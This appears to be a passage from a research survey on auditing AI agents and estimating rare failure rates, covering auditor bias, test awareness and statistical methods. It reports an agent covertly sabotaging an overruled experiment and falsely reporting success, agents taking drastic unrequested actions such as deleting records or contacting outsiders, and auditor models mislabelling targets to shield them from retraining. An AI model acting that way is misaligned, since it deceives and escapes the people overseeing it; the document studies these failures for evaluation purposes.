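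Part of the conflict probably arises because realism changes the scenario as well as the target's beliefs. GPT-5.5 is the clearest example. In ordinary audits, much of its misbehaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to stand down, and could reach no responsible person. The realistic audits never produced that combination, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. It had rarely voiced suspicion of a test to begin with, so there is little reason to credit the improvement to lower awareness. Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, refused openly harmful requests in ordinary audits, but often went along when a realistic audit placed the same harm inside routine work.

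A more realistic audit can weaken both kinds of suspicion at once, so the two could also cancel out. An agent may recognise a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities that vary independently.

The blackmail experiment is the best evidence that awareness of being tested can itself change a model's behaviour, because the scenario stayed the same while internal signals were suppressed. However, suppressing those signals may disturb more than the model's belief that it is being tested. In most audits, a tester can't say how much this awareness biases the results, and the bias may not always make models look safer than they are.

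### How the auditor's own context changes the result

An auditor's findings also depend on what its operators give it to read. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audit two coding agents, one based on Grok 4.5 and the other on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They scored reward hacking from 1 to 10 and ran about 20 audits for each combination.

The two targets averaged 4.8 and 3.9 with Grok as the auditor and no extra material, but scored near the bottom of the scale with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor. A tester who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that neither target had much of a problem.

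Giving the auditor a real codebase to draw on lowered Grok's two scores to 1.3 and 1.8. The judges also found the audits more realistic. Realism may have improved behaviour here too, but the codebase may simply have kept the auditor in an ordinary setting where it found fewer ways to tempt the target.

Giving the auditor transcripts of the target's performance on a related benchmark had the opposite effect, raising scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which suggests that it did not come mainly from learning the target's weaknesses. The auditor presumably learned from the abstract what reward hacking looks like and how to set up a task that invites it. The increase disappeared under a different description of the same behaviour, and neither the transcripts nor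 the abstract had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study, harmful compliance and giving in to pressure from the user.

Incentives in an auditor's instructions can affect its verdict too. Lynch and colleagues asked auditors to end each audit by labelling whether the target had followed its operator's orders. The targets had refused on ethical grounds, and the instructions said that a "non-compliant" label would lead to retraining that removed the refusal. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no errors. When the instructions reversed the consequence, all 30 labels were right.

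In falsification, a weak optimiser finds fewer violations, but it doesn't change the simulator or the requirement. An auditor model supplies the optimiser, the simulator and the requirement, so changing its prompt can change what it tries, how the simulated tools behave and what it reports. Testers who compare two models should therefore keep the auditor and everything it reads the same, and those who find nothing should try a different auditor before drawing a conclusion.

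### How much weight to give one alarming transcript

In case studies published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues used Petri to search for serious failures and then considered how much each one should count. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project, where the project leader overruled its objection to an experiment. The agent secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment appeared to run normally but had no effect. It reported success and admitted the change only when the leader asked pointed questions.

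Lynch and colleagues say that the weight of such a transcript depends first on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside an audit. They chose main examples in which the model voiced no suspicion of a test, but concede that this is far from enough to rule suspicion out. Gemini suspected a test in 12 of 20 runs of this scenario. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to show whether suspicion made a difference.

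They also ask why the model acted as it did, since mistakes and deception need different remedies. Their evidence includes what the model seemed to believe, which alternatives it had and what it did in similar runs. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that cancelling the job would alert the team and that the key was "to intervene subtly", so its action was very unlikely to have been a mistake. They treat such reasoning with caution, because it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

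Repeating the scenario shows whether the failure was a fluke. Gemini interfered in 19 of the 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Of 11 other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, once in its 20 runs. But the researchers had developed the scenario by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. A version adjusted to another model's weaknesses might have ranked the models differently. The researchers conclude that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but not how models compare.

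One transcript also may not show what a model usually does. In a scenario about a company founder hiding a payment to himself, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of the payment in one run, refused to help in another, and warned the investors behind the founder's back in a third. A developer who saw only the first run might train the model to be more suspicious of its users, and so make failures like the one in the third run more common.

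Even repeated runs may not measure the behaviour that first raised concern. In another case, Opus 4.5 could not send confidential safety results outside a fictional company, so it gave an employee the evidence and helped write the post that raised the matter with outsiders. Opus 4.5 later had no recorded failures in 20 runs, but the researchers had revised the scenario and counted only disclosures the model made itself, because they had no reliable automatic way to detect when it helped someone else make them.

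## From finding a failure to estimating how often it happens

A search that finds a failing scenario shows that an agent can fail. It doesn't show how often the agent will fail in use, because the search deliberately looked for situations in which the agent does badly. The failure rate in use depends on how often each situation arises and how often the agent fails when it does:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

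For a gearbox model, the second factor is always 0 or 1, but for an agent it can be anything in between.

A payment agent might fail 20 per cent of the time when it reads a forged invoice and 0.1 per cent of the time when it pays an ordinary bill. If forged invoices appear in one run in 10,000 and ordinary bills in half of all runs, forged invoices add 0.002 percentage points to the overall failure rate and ordinary bills add 0.05. Ordinary bills would then cause 25 times as many failures as forged invoices, although a search would probably find the forged-invoice failure first.

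A tester can measure how often an agent fails in a scenario by repeating it. Estimating how likely that scenario is to occur requires a probability model of everything the agent will encounter, which nobody has.

### One failure in a hundred runs

If an agent fails in some scenario 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A measure that counts an attack goal as achieved after a single successful attempt, as VeriGrey's does, will therefore often group this scenario with one where the agent fails every time.

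One failure in 100 runs also leaves the true rate very uncertain. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.4 per cent, so the upper limit is roughly 200 times the lower.

The runs that led the tester to a scenario shouldn't count towards its failure rate. Suppose a search tries 1,000 scenarios once each, and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each one. The agent will fail in about ten of them, and each of those will have an observed failure rate of 100 per cent. If the tester reruns them many times, the agent will fail in about 1 per cent of the runs, just as it would in the other 990 scenarios.

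### No failures in three hundred

A tester who sees no failures can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 per cent. For other numbers of runs, 3 divided by the number of runs is a good approximation of the bound.

The table shows what stronger claims would cost. *AgentAssay* spent $227 on 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, but estimates that a complex run with a frontier model costs $5 to $15.

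| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | At 3 cents a run | At $5 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 | 300 | $9 | $1,500 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | $90 | $15,000 |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 | 30,000 | $900 | $150,000 |
| Fails less than once in a million | 3 million | $90,000 | $15 million |

The bound applies only to the situations the tester sampled. If all 300 runs used the same inbox, it applies only to that inbox. If the runs used 300 inboxes drawn at random from real customers, it applies to those customers for as long as their email stays similar. If a language model generated the inboxes, the bound applies to the kinds of inboxes that model tends to generate.

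The oracle matters too. If the check catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to about 2 per cent.

### The most likely path to a failure

Adaptive stress testing adds likelihood to the search itself. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, state the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t) subject to s_t ∈ E

Here the s terms are states of the simulation, the a terms are disturbances, and E is the set of failures. In one example, a car approaches a crosswalk, and the disturbances are a pedestrian's movements and errors in the car's sensors. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances step by step. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a collision, and otherwise a reward at each step based on the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the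 most probable path that ends in a collision earns the highest total.

For example, a pedestrian might reach the car through three movements that each have probability 0.5, so the path has probability 0.125. Another path to the car, with two ordinary steps of probability 0.9 each and a sudden leap of probability 0.01, has probability 0.0081. Both paths are counterexamples in falsification, but adaptive stress testing ranks the first higher because it is more likely.

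This matters because in many settings a failure is almost always possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. The paper also describes a version of the method that looks for likely failures in a new system that an older one avoids, and uses it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with its predecessor. A developer replacing the model inside an agent similarly wants to know where the new version is likely to fail when the old one would not.

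Koren and colleagues point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure. The total failure rate can still be much higher, because many unlikely paths can lead to failure. A million different paths, each with a probability of one in a billion, add up to a failure rate of one in 1,000.

They also warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. An engineer can describe a pedestrian's acceleration with a bell-shaped curve. For a tool result written in prose, the likelihood term would have to be the probability that a real tool or correspondent would return that text, given the agent's call, the state of the world and the conversation so far.

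A language model can assign a probability to any text, but this reflects what the model would write, which may differ from what arrives in real inboxes. The probability also shrinks with length, so a search that maximised it would favour short emails. If every token has probability 0.8, an email of 50 tokens has a probability of about one in 70,000, and one of 500 tokens has less than one in 10⁴⁸. The exact wording seldom matters, so the tester needs the combined probability of all emails with the same meaning, such as the thousands of possible emails saying that a bill is overdue.

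It would be more practical to sort tool results into types, such as "timeout", "two matching contacts" or "request for urgent payment", and count how often each type follows each kind of call in the logs of a working agent. The likelihood term would then be the logarithm of that frequency. This ignores differences in wording within a type, which can affect how a model behaves. It also fails for attackers, because what they send next month may not match the frequencies in last month's logs.

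### Making failures common and correcting for it

The agent's own random choices are easier to handle because a language model computes a probability for every token it writes. Importance sampling uses those probabilities to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe directly.

If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none. Importance sampling instead runs a modified system in which the failure is common, then corrects for the modification. If p is the original distribution of runs and q is the modified one, called the proposal, the estimate from N runs of the proposal is

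μ̂ = (1/N) Σ Φ(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where Φ(yᵢ) is 1 if run yᵢ failed and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the run's weight.

Suppose an agent pays a bill twice with probability 0.0001, and the modified version does so with probability 0.2 because every failing run is 2,000 times as likely. In 1,000 runs of the modified agent, about 200 fail. Each failure has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which matches the original agent's failure probability.

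In practice, a proposal rarely raises the probability of every kind of failure equally. Suppose the agent can pay twice because it misreads a timeout (probability 0.00004) or because it receives two reminders (0.00006). The proposal raises the first probability to 0.2 but lowers the second to one in a million. In about 99.9% of batches of 1,000 runs, the second kind of failure never appears and the estimate is around 0.00004, less than half the true value. In the rest, a single failure with a weight of 60 typically pushes the estimate to about 0.06, which is 600 times too high. The average over many batches is right, but a tester usually has only one batch, and its estimate will probably look precise but be too low.

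Long runs make this worse, because a run's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the ratio is 1.1 at every token, the weight is 117 after 50 tokens and about 5 × 10²⁰ after 500.

In principle, the method extends to agents. If the original and modified agents work in the same simulated environment, the probabilities of the tool results appear in both p and q and cancel. The weight then depends only on the tokens the model wrote. A tester could therefore estimate how often an agent fails in one scenario without knowing how likely that scenario is. But a typical trace is much longer than 500 tokens, and the tester needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't fully reveal.

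### Three studies of rare outputs

Three papers from 2026 estimate very small probabilities in language models, none of them in agents with tools. The first, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026), is the only one that varies the input. Parulekar and Liu feed a model random strings of tokens, always take its top-ranked next token, and estimate how often that token is a particular target.

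A method called splitting breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones. It scores how close the model is to choosing the target, keeps the cases above a threshold, makes variations of them and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the cases pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million. The method varies the model's internal values instead of its text, since numbers are easier to adjust gradually than words.

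Parulekar and Liu tested very small models, with one, two or four layers, on probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Older methods that searched through input text often found no examples of the rarest events and estimated their probability as zero. Another older method tended to overestimate. The new method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one target to another. Across the methods, this variation ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (a factor of 4 to more than 1,000). The new method may also reach internal values that no real text would produce, and so count inputs that could never occur.

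In September, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to a model's random outputs for a fixed prompt (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). They build the proposal distribution by training a small change to the model's weights. A smooth training signal pushes the model towards the event, and a penalty keeps it close to the original model. The signal doesn't have to capture the whole event. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, they suggest rewarding only the delete command, because the failure can't happen without it.

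The experiments used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. In most cases, the event was a chosen word appearing in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. The researchers could accurately calculate the true probabilities of these events from the models' next-token probabilities, so they could check estimates as low as 10⁻⁹.

For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples were enough to bring 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The method first had to be trained on 38,400 other samples for each event, but even including that training, it typically took hundreds or thousands of times less compute than plain sampling at these probabilities.

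The advantage shrank when the event required three words instead of one. The method then used more compute than plain sampling for six of ten events, once training was included, and at best used about 35 times less. These ten events were also more common, which favours plain sampling. Still, most agent failures consist of several actions, so they probably resemble the three-word events more than the single-word ones.

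*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that does not need a modified version of the model. The model writes many responses in parallel, and the method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies responses from promising groups that have few members and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

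For example, 100 unfinished responses might start with a weight of 0.01 each, with 96 looking ordinary and 4 looking promising. The method runs 50 continuations from each group, giving each ordinary one a weight of 0.0192 and each promising one a weight of 0.0008. If the only failures are five of the promising continuations, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0008, or 0.4 per cent.

In estimating the probability of a toxic story from TinyStories-33M, a tiny model, the best version's average over 40 repetitions came within 1 per cent of the reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, but the individual estimates varied by more than that average. The reference value could itself easily be wrong by a quarter, because it came from about a million samples, which at that rate contain only about 13 toxic stories. At best, the method was about twice as sample-efficient as plain sampling in this test.

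The same researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a more realistic model, on harmful requests that it answered between 0.25 and 3.8 per cent of the time. The better version of the method had errors of 14 to 26 per cent. For disinformation requests, which the model answered 2.6 per cent of the time, the estimates varied by about 20 per cent of the true rate, roughly what plain sampling would give with the same number of responses (1,024). The method had a clear advantage only for the rarest category.

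Because every response comes from the original model, a tester can reuse the samples after widening the definition of a failure. This would be useful to agent testers, who often revise their rules. In one test with a much wider definition, two methods with specially built proposals underestimated the new failure rate by about 60 per cent, while the new method's errors were between 1 and 14 per cent.

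For an agent, methods like those of Yang and Liu estimate the second factor in the formula at the start of this section, which is how often a model fails on one prompt. They don't estimate how often users will send that prompt. A failure rate of one in a billion, estimated for one inbox, doesn't carry over to another that contains a planted instruction. Parulekar and Liu do vary the input, but they use random strings of tokens, which don't resemble real inboxes either.

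### Checking whether a new version is worse

Developers often need to know only whether an update has made an agent worse, which they can test on a fixed set of scenarios without a model of the world. To test this, *AgentAssay* computes a 95 per cent confidence interval for the agent's pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85 per cent, an agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs is inconclusive after 100 runs but passes after 200.

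To compare two versions, *AgentAssay* requires both a statistically significant drop and a drop large enough to matter. The number of runs needed for each version is

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] / δ²

where p_b and p_c are the old and new pass rates, δ is the difference between them, and the z terms set the chances of a false alarm and a missed regression. With 5 per cent for the first and 10 per cent for the second, detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent takes 215 runs of each version. The paper's text says about 100, which is roughly right for comparing one version with a fixed standard but too few when the tester has to measure both.

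The formula also shows why it is hard to detect changes in the rate of rare failures. If an update doubles the rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, a tester needs about 25,600 runs of each version to detect the increase reliably.

Stopping early saves some runs. The sequential test in *AgentAssay* keeps a running total. If the acceptable pass rate is 90 per cent and the unacceptable rate is 80, each pass subtracts 0.118 and each failure adds 0.693. The test ends with a pass when the total reaches −2.25 and with a fail when it reaches 2.89. Twenty straight passes or five straight failures from the start are therefore enough to end it. By the paper's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90 or 80 per cent.

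A large test suite needs a further correction. With 50 scenarios and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 92 per cent if the tests are independent. *AgentAssay* uses a stricter standard to allow for this, which again raises the number of runs needed.

It also compares compact summaries of traces, including details such as tool use, instead of only passes and failures. In its experiments, comparing summaries had an 86 per cent chance of detecting changes that the pass-or-fail results never detected. However, a change in behaviour isn't necessarily for the worse, so someone still has to look at what the test found.

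### The chance of seeing something new

All of these estimates concern failures that a tester can already recognise. Good–Turing estimation gives the probability that the next sample will be of a kind not seen before. If f₁ kinds of event have each appeared exactly once in n independent samples, that probability is about f₁/n. For example, if 12 tool sequences each appeared once in 1,000 independent runs, the next run should have about a 1.2 per cent chance of showing a new sequence.

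*AgentAssay* instead estimates coverage from the number of missing sequences. Thousands of missing sequences could account for only 1 per cent of runs.

Fuzzing researchers use the same idea to estimate residual risk, the chance that the next input would expose a failure after a campaign has found none. If every failure involves some new behaviour, the chance of a new failure can't exceed the chance of new behaviour, which gives an estimated limit of 1.2 per cent in the example. The simpler rule for 1,000 clean runs gives 0.3 per cent, but it assumes that the check would have recognised a failure. The Good–Turing estimate requires only that we can tell one kind of behaviour from another.

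The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied a related measure to motion-sensor data. The share of poorly covered situations rose as they described each activity in more detail, reaching about 95 per cent with the finest description. For an agent, recording only tool names might give an estimate of 1.2 per cent, while recording the full text of every call would make almost every run unique and bring the estimate close to 100 per cent. A failure may also involve nothing new, as when the bank agent uses its ordinary payment tool to pay a stranger.

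### When a search chose the samples

Good–Turing assumes that every sample comes independently from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption by design, because it uses each result to choose what to try next.

If a fuzzer has made 10,000 runs and seen ten tool sequences exactly once, the formula gives a 0.1 per cent chance that the next run will produce a new sequence. But if the fuzzer has just found a planted text that gets the agent past an earlier obstacle, perhaps 5 per cent of that text's mutants will lead to new sequences. The formula's estimate for the next run is then far too low, because it averages over the whole campaign, and most of the campaign came before the discovery.

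Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz called this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021). They found that estimators made for black-box fuzzing substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns, and they proposed estimators that account for the bias. An engineer relying on the uncorrected estimates could stop a campaign much too early.

The way a fuzzer treats new seeds can also distort the count of sequences seen once. VeriGrey makes extra mutants of any text that produced a new tool sequence. If one of these mutants produces the same sequence again, that sequence no longer counts as seen once. The estimate of how much remains to be found then falls only because the fuzzer went back to the same text.

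Correcting for the bias would still only estimate what the fuzzer is likely to find next. Users don't choose their requests by mutating ones that caused problems, so the fuzzer's failure rate can be far higher than the rate in use. It can also be lower if the fuzzer hasn't adequately tested something that users do every day.

### Two budgets

The safest remedy is to use separate runs for searching and estimating. After the search, the tester stops adapting the scenarios and draws new ones at random from logs of real use. The search still helps because the tester can turn each failure it found into a check for the random sample.

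When the important situations are too rare to appear in such a sample, the tester can estimate a failure rate for each type of situation and weight it by how often that type occurs. In the earlier example of an adaptive search, the agent failed four of ten tests with fake tool results and none of ten with rude users. Suppose fake results occur in 0.1 per cent of logged runs and rude users in 5 per cent.

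| Type of test | Share of real runs | Failures in tests | Estimated contribution to the failure rate | 95% upper bound on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake tool results | 0.1% | 4 of 10 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Rude users | 5% | 0 of 10 | 0% | 1.3% |

A search for failures would favour tests with fake tool results, but someone estimating the overall failure rate should run more tests with rude users. Rude users are much more common than fake tool results, and ten tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

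This calculation needs the tests within each type to resemble what happens in use, so the tester can't take the figures directly from a search that kept making its tests harder. It also needs logs, which a new product doesn't have. A limited release in which a human approves every payment could supply them, although users may behave differently once the approvals stop. For attacks, the tester can still report how often the agent fails against a specified attacker and number of attempts, but can't use logs to determine how often future attackers will try.
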